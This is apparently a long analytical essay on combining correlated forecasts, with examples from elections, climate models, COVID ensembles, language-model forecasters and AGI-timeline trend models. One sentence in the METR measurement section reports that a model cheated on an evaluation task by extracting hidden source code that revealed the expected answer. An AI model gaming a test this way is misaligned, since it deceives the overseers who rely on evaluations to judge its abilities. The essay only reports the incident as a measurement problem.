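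The same formula applies to Krüger's three forecasters, who each saw one of three signals. Their errors had a variance of 3.5 and a correlation of 0.71, because any two of them lacked the same third signal and were exposed to the same noise. The formula gives their average an error variance of 2.83, which matches his table. The three therefore count as 1.2 independent forecasters, but someone with all three signals would have had an error variance of only 1.5. The effective number measures how much a plain average improves accuracy, so forecasters with a low effective number may still know a good deal more together than their average reflects.

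Forecasts become too narrow when an analyst leaves out the error that panel members share. The analyst can do this by multiplying the members' curves together at full weight, as if they were independent evidence, which divides the variance by n. (The logarithmic pool avoids this because its weights add up to one.) The analyst can also report the standard error of the panel's average, which is the spread divided by √n, as if the members were a random sample scattered around the truth. Or the analyst can treat the spread itself as the whole uncertainty, for example by reporting the range that contains the middle 80% of the members' median dates.

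The next table compares these methods for a panel of twenty calibrated forecasters with σ = 10 years. Each method produces an interval centred on the average date and labelled 80%, and the columns show roughly how often that interval would contain the true date. All calculations assume bell curves.

| Basis of the interval | Actual coverage if ρ = 0.5 | Actual coverage if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 22% | 11% |
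| Members multiplied as independent evidence | 31% | 25% |
| Spread of the members' dates | 79% | 48% |
| One member's stated range | 92% | 85% |
| Linear pool | 97% | 88% |

The linear pool is too wide in both columns, as the theorem requires. The excess is smaller when the errors are more correlated because the forecasts disagree less. Using the spread works well at a correlation of 0.5 and badly at 0.8, and the analyst can't tell from the dates which case applies.

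The last two rows hold only if the members are calibrated. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and every member overlooks the shared error, so that each states a range covering only individual error. The linear pool's 80% interval would then contain the true date about 63% of the time.

Experiments on people's probability judgements support the same conclusion. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) tested two theoretical predictions about averaging several judges' estimates. The first was that averages of independent estimates would distinguish well between true and false statements, and the second was that averages of estimates that differ only by random error could be well calibrated. The results supported both. A forecaster who expects averaging to produce good calibration should therefore not claim the extra certainty that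 would come from averaging independent estimates.

### State polls and the 2016 election

Election forecasts show how much the assumed correlation between errors can matter when forecasters have nearly the same data. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning, while the Princeton Election Consortium gave her about 99%. Both relied heavily on state polls. Silver's model allowed for a substantial polling error in the same direction across many states, and the Princeton model for only a very small one. Clinton led the polling averages in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and lost all three by less than a percentage point.

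A simplified election shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of nine equally important states and needs to win five. Polling averages in each state have errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, so her chance in any one state is 77%. If the errors are independent, her chance of winning at least five states is 97%. With the same polls, that chance falls to 84% if half of the error variance is common to all nine states, and to 77%, the same as for a single state, if all of it is.

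The chance of losing three particular states changes even more, from 1.2% if the errors are independent to 23% if they are fully shared. More polls would not have helped much, because they would have reduced only the individual part of the error, which was already cancelling out.

One forecast gave Clinton about a 29% chance of losing and the other about 1%, so her defeat is strong evidence for the first over the second, though it cannot show that 71% was the right probability of her winning. The two models also differed in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to correlation, but correlation alone can produce a gap of that size, as in the nine-state example.

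### Climate models

Climate scientists often average the output of many models, assuming that their errors will partly cancel. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) finds that 24 models that contributed to an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provide far less than 24 models' worth of independent information. Pennell and Reichler compared each model's simulation of 1979 to 1999 with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature. For each quantity, they mapped where each model was too high or too low, then measured how similar the maps were.

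They first removed the error pattern common to the models so that they could look for further similarities. Their two methods still gave an effective count of only about 7.5 or 9 for the 24 models. When they kept the common pattern in, one method gave 3 to 4. The other method's result changed little because it removes most of that pattern automatically.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those from the formula for the average. The method that gave 3 to 4 uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between models. If all the correlations are equal, it reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²), which gives a higher count than the variance formula because ρ is squared. A count of 3 to 4 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and averaging 24 models with that correlation is about as good as averaging two independent ones. This conversion is rough because the real correlations vary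 between pairs of models and between quantities.

Some research centres had contributed several versions of one model, but when Pennell and Reichler removed six near-duplicates, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Models from different institutions also resembled one another, probably because their builders work at similar resolutions and simplify the same physical processes in similar ways. A 25th model would have added about 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if it had been independent of the other 24.

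The study measured errors in simulating the recent climate, and models that share those errors might not share errors about future warming. Pennell and Reichler acknowledge this, but think it reasonable to suspect that similar models also produce too narrow a range of projections. On an AI timelines panel, removing people from the same organisation may likewise reduce shared errors less than one would hope.

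### The COVID-19 ensemble

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from dozens of teams during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, asked why the combined forecast was only slightly better than the best single model. From April 2020 to November 2021, the combined forecast's average error was 34% smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the latest observation. The best single model's error was 33% smaller, and that of the median model of the 28 was 13% smaller.

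They compare this with an ideal case in which all 28 models are only 5% better than the baseline but have unbiased, independent errors. They calculate that the ensemble would then be 97% better, by dividing the average error by 28. But averaging divides the variance by 28, so it divides the typical error by √28, or 5.3. The improvement should therefore be about 82%, which is still far above the actual 34%.

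Dudley and Eisenberg measured the correlation between the errors of models that had forecast weekly cases between July 2020 and December 2022. The average for a pair of models was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups, the average within a group was 0.82, and many pairs were above 0.95.

At a correlation of 0.60, 28 models count as 1.6 independent ones, and their average has a typical error 78% as large as one model's. The median model was 13% better than the baseline, so the ensemble would be about 32% better, close to what happened. The match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases, the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths, and the real models differed in quality and were biased. Even so, a correlation this large is enough to explain most of the missing improvement.

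The ensemble was still useful because nobody knew in advance which model would be best, but it did not always match the best model. The agency's influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022. Dudley and Eisenberg argue that forecasting hubs should reward teams for information that the other models lack, even if their forecasts are somewhat less accurate. They also suggest combining similar models first and then combining the groups, so that a method doesn't dominate the average simply because many teams use it.

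### Language models as forecasters

Language models make it easy to assemble a panel of any size, so it matters whether their errors are independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some outcomes might have been in the training data, but the average was 0.78 after excluding the questions that looked most likely to have leaked.

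Spiro estimates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, while the formula for the effective number gives 1.2. Averaging the three models would reduce the variance of their errors by about 15%, compared with two-thirds for three independent models.

Every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, which alone produces a high correlation, so the 0.77 does not mean that the models made the same mistakes three-quarters of the time. If two forecasters chose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions where yes and no were equally common, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures were also calculated from errors that include the outcome in the same way.

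All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The average of their forecasts is therefore also too high. Human forecasters may share some of this bias. On questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasts on Metaculus were too high in roughly the same subject areas as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. In technology, both were too high by 25 percentage points on average. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. With only five areas and 16 technology questions, this evidence is at most suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a language model's forecast as an independent check on human opinion.

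Questions about fixed quantities partly avoid the problem with yes-or-no outcomes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions before any discussion, with each error measured in orders of magnitude. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers correlated at 0.59 would be worth 1.65. The error of a team of thirty copies was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have lowered it by 74 to 79%.

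All fifteen models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which would correlate their errors even if they had nothing else in common. After the researchers removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Similar training text or something about the questions themselves could cause this remaining correlation. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of it, because leaving out the doubtful questions changed the shared errors by only about 5%.

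Making the models disagree more did not help much either. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, more than quadrupled the spread within a team but changed its error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. That was a larger gain than from adding copies, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. All these models were fairly small, and none used extended reasoning, so the exact numbers may not hold for today's strongest systems.

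Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found larger gains by learning the models' weights from past outcomes. He put questions from the prediction market Manifold to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. To keep memorised answers out of the test, he evaluated the combinations on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The table gives each combination's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

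| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on 160 earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Learned linear weights (logistic regression), same training | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |

The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and had almost no relation to how accurate each model was alone. This agrees with the theory, since a model with distinctive errors can help cancel the other models' errors. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

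The drop from 0.313 to 0.241 is less impressive than it looks, because the plain average scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% and the best combination scored only slightly better than that constant. Part of the improvement must come from correcting overconfidence. Douven also found a two-model formula that scored 0.243 and can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. But the learned weights were also better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which moving every forecast closer to 50% would not achieve. Given one event that happened and one that did not, they gave the first a higher probability 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average, which is no better than chance.

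The evidence for the linear weights is also uneven. They beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, and their better score came from large gains on some questions. The neural network had a worse score but beat the average on 62. Both methods needed the 160 earlier questions with known outcomes to learn which models' errors could cancel, and AGI forecasts have no such record.

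## Several trend lines with the same causes

Many AGI forecasters extend trends in what AI systems can already do. The same spending on chips and the same few models drive most of these trends, and often one forecaster has chosen the inputs for all of them. When several trends reach their thresholds at about the same date, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the trends were independent.

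### Turning a trend into a date

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs a current level, a growth rate, a threshold and a shape for the curve. If a time horizon of H₀ hours doubles every d days, it reaches a threshold of H₁ hours after

t = d × log₂(H₁/H₀) days.

Suppose AI systems can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, so the horizon has to double about seven times. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of tasks, and fitted three doubling times to the results.

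| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

These three fits use overlapping data, so their median is not the middle of three independent opinions. Every model in the fit since 2024 is also in the other two, and the fit since 2019 adds only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the fit since 2023. The median also depends on which starting years the analyst happened to try. Two more fits, starting in 2020 and 2021, would probably move it towards the slow end without adding any evidence.

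The fits differ because growth has been faster since 2024, and the forecaster has to judge whether that will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A few more months of data may not settle the question. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously more capable.

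METR has since added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to a working year would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

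Forecasters who extend the same trend tend to miss in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. The working week in Faisal's account is at the top of her range, although METR measured it with different tasks. Anyone who kept to the long-run trend would have been further off.

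### Errors in the starting point

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on about 230 tasks of different lengths. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Until March 2026, the calculation penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. METR (2026) explained that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and listed other choices that could change the results. The last two columns below convert each change into a delay in reaching any fixed threshold.

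| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Delay if doubling takes 89 days | Delay if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty, now removed | Up to 20% lower | 0.9 months | 2.1 months |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | 1.8 months | 4.0 months |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6 only) | 40% lower | 2.1 months | 4.8 months |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower | 1.5 months | 3.3 months |
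| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 2.9 months either way | 6.5 months either way |

Each of these matters less than the choice between the slowest and fastest doubling times, which moves the date by two years. But their effects may not cancel out, because most of the reasonable alternatives METR considered lower the recent 50% horizons. Many forecasts start from METR's figures, and they all share the same error. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers, businesspeople and journalists cite the chart.

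The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on those tasks to fit, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. No task in the suite took more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the other lengths were estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it also warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source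 code that detailed the expected answer.

Measurement errors can affect the growth rate too. When METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with a new one, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the two fits covered mostly the same models. The shorter doubling time alone brings the 2,000-hour date forward by eight months.

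### When the curve matters more than the data

The forecasts so far assume a constant doubling time. In the accelerating version of the trend model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.6. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

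The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. After t months it is H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. The table starts from H₀ = 15 minutes, the 80% horizon that Lifland and Jurkovic used for early 2025, and leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as the effect of AI on the speed of research.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
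|---|---|---|
| One working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| One working year | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 working years | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. With a constant doubling time, the trend reaches those two horizons more than five years apart. On the accelerating curve, it reaches them only 13 months apart, so Lifland's great uncertainty about the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date.

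A computational physicist who examined the model's code in 2025 objected that the starting point hardly matters either. If the horizon had begun at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need about 36 more doublings. With a constant doubling time these would take over 13 years, but on the accelerating curve they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months. He also objected that the model had no range for the 10% figure, one of the most influential numbers in the forecast. Infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and he saw little evidence for this one.

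Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about it. He still thought acceleration plausible, especially at long horizons, because the step from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems likely to be much easier than the step from one-day to ten-day tasks. The critic doubted this for language models, because they have many more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. Lifland also defended including factors that nobody can yet measure, since leaving them out is also a judgement. He said that someone who rejected the built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model would still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance by the end of 2027.

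Lifland had a reasonable case for including an accelerating curve, but the critic was right about its influence. Lifland gave the curve a 45% chance, so nearly half of the simulated dates depended on a formula nobody had been able to test.

Early data can't test acceleration well, because the two curves begin almost identically. After five months, both give a horizon of about 32 minutes. After a year, the constant doubling time gives 95 minutes and the accelerating curve gives 115, a difference much smaller than METR's usual error. After three years, they give 64 hours and about 9,900 hours. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 as strong evidence against acceleration, because a line on an *AI 2027* chart reached four hours by the end of that year. But the model's median inputs give only about an hour by the end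 of 2025 on either curve, so the result counted more against the steep line on the chart than against acceleration.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This supports a constant doubling time over that period but doesn't rule out a later change in the growth rate. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because growth has not slowed and small changes in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

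The shape of a trend also depends on the measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. A curve that accelerates when measured in hours of human work could be straight on another reasonable scale. A forecaster can still extend a trend in hours to a threshold in hours, but acceleration on that scale does not show that ability in general is accelerating.

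### What a shaded band leaves out

The shaded band around a trend line does not always show the range in which the author expects the outcome to fall. In their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best RE-Bench scores so far and drew an 80% band around the date at which AI systems would match the best human. The band covered only uncertainty about the highest possible score, which they gave a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. They wrote that the band was "not meant to represent an epistemic state", meaning that it did not show what they believed.

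They estimated that a change of 0.25 in the highest score moves the date by about half a year. On that estimate, an 80% interval spans roughly 15 months. Lifland's 80% interval for the same event, which also allowed for everything else he was unsure of, spanned more than five years.

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, also shows only how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, those doubling times give a 2,000-hour horizon in 2.0 to 3.1 years. The estimates from METR's other fits, 1.7 and 3.7 years, both fall outside that range because the interval does not account for the possibility that growth will speed up or slow down.

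### Two models that moved together

In April 2025 Lifland's medians from the two superhuman-coder models were close. A month later he revised both in response to feedback.

| Lifland's forecast | April 2025 median and 80% interval | May 2025 median and 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2029 (2026 to 2052) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to 2095) |

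These two models had much in common, though independent models could also both move two years later by chance. Both used METR's time horizons, the first for the whole forecast and the second for one of its seven gaps, and both used the same three possible curves. Lifland based his estimate of the time needed to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough on one forecast, which he shortened for the trend model because METR's AI systems were already cheaper than people. Both models also allowed for AI companies having better systems than they had released, and for AI speeding up research along the way. The coding error that the team later found, worth about nine months, was in the calculation of this speed-up.

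The two models' medians were revised by similar amounts, which suggests a change to something that affected both models throughout, such as the research speed-up, or several changes at once. A longer doubling time alone would have delayed the trend model's median much more than the other's. The trend model needed 16 doublings of 4.5 months each to get from 15 minutes to Lifland's median threshold of ten years, so lengthening every doubling by a third would add two years. The gap in the other model needed about five doublings of about three months each, so the same change would add only about five months. Both figures leave out any speed-up in research. The inference is weak because the medians are rounded to whole years.

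The medians depended more on the forecaster than on the model. In April, Lifland's medians from the two models were a year apart, and Jurkovic's were both 2027. But FutureSearch's forecasters got a median of 2032 when they put their own estimates into the benchmarks-and-gaps model. So when two models use one person's inputs, their agreement mostly shows that the person is consistent.

### Three anchors in one model

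In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two ways to forecast when there will be an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose over its human software engineers. The group had relied on time horizons, but could not say which horizon the milestone required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now also uses coding uplift (how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies) and the revenue of the leading AI developer.

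The uplift method is the easiest to follow. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast, that this uplift's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If the milestone required an uplift of 32, as in the group's full model, it would arrive only three and a half months later. But if the current uplift were 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, the milestone would arrive about a year later. For this method, the current uplift is a larger source of uncertainty than the threshold.

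All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he was struck that the methods agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. The methods are partly independent, because the three measurements can go wrong for different reasons.

| Anchor | Main source of data | Errors of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's tasks | Choice of tasks, estimated task lengths, cheating |
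| Coding uplift | Surveys of AI company employees, expert judgement | Employees may overestimate their speed-up, and surveys cover different people |
| Revenue | Company income | Prices, profit margins, share of computing power that serves customers |

An error in METR's task lengths does not change a company's revenue, so the agreement is some evidence against a large error in any one measurement. However, all three dates come from one model. For each method, the group worked out the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) that an automated coder would need. The model then estimated when a company would reach that level, using the same assumptions about chips, researchers and the effect of AI on research. If those assumptions are too optimistic, all three dates are too early.

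The anchors also track the same underlying progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, and AI Futures Project took it to be rising by 15 points a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A year's gain of 15 points has therefore accompanied a roughly eightfold increase in the horizon and, according to AI Futures Project, a tenfold rise in revenue. METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though at very different absolute levels. Such trends can confirm that progress is broad, but they are not separate evidence of how long it will continue.

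Finally, the same people chose the thresholds. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. They tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the results of the simplified uplift model when he chose his uplift inputs.

Suppose the three methods share an error with a standard deviation of 2 years, and each also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A single method then has a typical error of 2.5 years. Averaging the three lowers it to 2.2 years, compared with 1.4 if all of the error were independent. By the formula for the effective number, the three are equivalent to about 1.3 independent methods. These numbers would justify Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence, but not a large one.

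His colleagues dealt with the shared error more directly. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and limitations in the model. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. Brendan Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Both adjustments were meant to cover errors that agreement among the anchors could not have revealed.

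Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. He treated this as a further sign of agreement and moved his forecast one month earlier. But the group's measures for the comparison include AI's effect on the speed of software research, so this is not a fully separate check either.

### Causes that move every trend

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay several forecasts at once. Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If the other half comes from computing power and its growth rate is cut in half, progress slows to 75% of its former speed and each milestone takes a third longer to reach. The 2,000-hour horizon moves from 2.5 to 3.3 years away, and Kokotajlo's uplift date from 21 to 28 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computing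 power to find better algorithms. Better METR tasks or employee surveys would not reduce this uncertainty.

A speed-up would affect every trend too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that suggests higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, growth should slow when spending does. If METR is right, faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. In either case, trends in horizons, uplift and revenue would probably change together.

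Expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power also respond to the same events. Survey respondents and traders see the same new AI models and read the same charts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the three approaches as independent and argue that a shift towards earlier dates in all of them strengthens the signal, though they add that all three share significant limitations. But if one surprising AI model moved all three forecasts, the shifts would reflect one piece of news.

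Measurements of real work come closer to an independent check, because they avoid an error that benchmarks share. Most benchmarks use clearly specified tasks that a computer can mark, and AI does worse when success is hard to define. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-define tasks. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

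Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks in their own research that AI can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. That gap is about five doublings, so if doublings take four months, a forecaster who ignored it would put every benchmark-based date more than a year and a half too early.

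Lifland had allowed for a gap between METR's tasks and real work. In 2025 he estimated that a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on real work, but set the threshold on METR's tasks at ten years, twenty times as long. If the gap stays near Naam's estimates, that allowance is too small by about one doubling, which takes roughly four months. The forecast would be much further off if the gap kept growing, as Naam believes it will. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

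The same company's figures look different at lower success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they're becoming reliable at short ones, and a forecast of when companies can do without human engineers depends on both.

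## How to build and test a composite forecast

A forecaster can simulate the future thousands of times, with each run producing one date, and use the distribution of dates as the forecast instead of combining medians. A simulation handles stages with skewed durations, parallel conditions and shared causes correctly if the forecaster includes them, but it cannot correct wrong inputs or a wrong structure. The forecaster therefore also has to set aside some probability for model error and test the method on questions that resolve sooner than AGI.

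### Setting up the simulation

A forecast needs a definition clear enough for a stranger to decide whether the event has happened. Even careful organisations can get this wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its AGI question compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text, but with the best human performance in a footnote. The forecaster also has to state which events the forecast assumes won't happen. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no pandemic, nuclear war or solar flare, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. A forecast of the actual date has to include these possibilities, each with its own probability.

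Next comes a diagram of how the components join: which stages follow one another, which conditions the event needs, and which routes are alternatives. Each component gets a distribution, including any chance that it never finishes. The forecaster then looks for anything that would move more than one component, such as chip supply, investment, regulation, or a measurement from which several trends start. Each of these becomes a variable of its own, and a single run goes as follows:

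1. Pick one model structure at random, with probabilities equal to the weights the forecaster gives the structures.
2. Draw one value for each shared cause and keep it for the whole run.
3. Draw each component's duration or date from its distribution, given those values.
4. Join the components. Add up stages in sequence, take the latest date if the event needs every condition, and take the earliest if any one is enough.
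5. Record the date, or "never", and start again.

In step 2, it is easy to draw the shared cause separately for each component by mistake. Suppose the five exponential stages from earlier, each with a median of two years, all depend on chip supply, which makes a stage last half as long, the usual time or twice as long, with equal chances. If each run draws chip supply once for all five stages, the median total is 13 years and the 80% interval runs from 5 to 34 years. If it draws chip supply separately for each stage, the median is about 15 years and the interval shrinks to roughly 7 to 29. Each stage has the same distribution either way, but with separate draws a shortage in one stage tends to be offset by a surplus in another.

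When the forecaster can't name the cause of some dependence, a correlation has to stand in for it. Lifland and Jurkovic's bell curves, correlated at 0.7, are an example of a Gaussian copula, which understates how often several components go badly wrong together. If one gap falls in the slowest tenth of its range, a second has a 47% chance of doing so too. The chance is 27% for the slowest hundredth and 16% for the slowest thousandth, and it approaches zero further out. But a war that closed most chip factories would push every gap to its extreme at once. The forecaster can add such a war as a shared cause in step 2, or replace the bell curves with Student's t distributions, which divide all the scores in a run by one shared random number so that they can become extreme together. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance that the second gap is also extreme never drops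 below 39%.

Step 1 matters when forecasters disagree about how to model the event. For their August 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues each gave weights to the three ways of anchoring their model and combined the results as a weighted mixture, or linear pool. This keeps the disagreement between the models, which an average of the three medians would lose. The same method works for corrections that a forecaster only half believes. Halstead thought the model allowed implausibly long and short gaps between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Each run therefore drew a maximum gap of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal chances, and a quarter of the runs also had a minimum gap of six months.

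The forecaster reads off the forecast by sorting the dates, with every "never" at the end. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000th date is the 10% quantile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90% quantile. If more than 1,000 runs ended in "never", the 80% interval has no upper end. Chance variation between runs is a minor problem. Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure how changes to his models moved their medians, and warned that the results were imprecise by a month or two. More runs would have reduced that imprecision but would not have corrected any mistakes in the models.

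### Holding back probability for model error

Lifland's two models of April 2025 gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030. In AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, he explained that the models might rest on confused thinking, use a poor framework, or leave out important factors. He also gave some weight to other heuristics and models, which on the whole suggested later dates.

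After a month of feedback, Lifland's changes had moved the two models' medians later by 18 and 15 months. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to one and 8 to the other. Correcting the coding error that the team found in December added about another nine months. The published intervals were wide enough to contain the new medians, but they came from varying the inputs within a fixed structure, so they did not account for the chance that the structure was wrong.

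In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad he had added time to the model's forecast of December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate to him. His new forecast was also later than the new model's, but by a smaller margin, because he and his colleagues had tested that model much more thoroughly. His judgment about 2030 is provisional, since the event had not yet happened.

A reserve for model error need not be a shift of the median. It can be an explicit share r of the runs, which take their dates from a deliberately broad fallback curve W(t) instead of from the models' combined curve M(t):

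F(t) = (1 − r) × M(t) + r × W(t).

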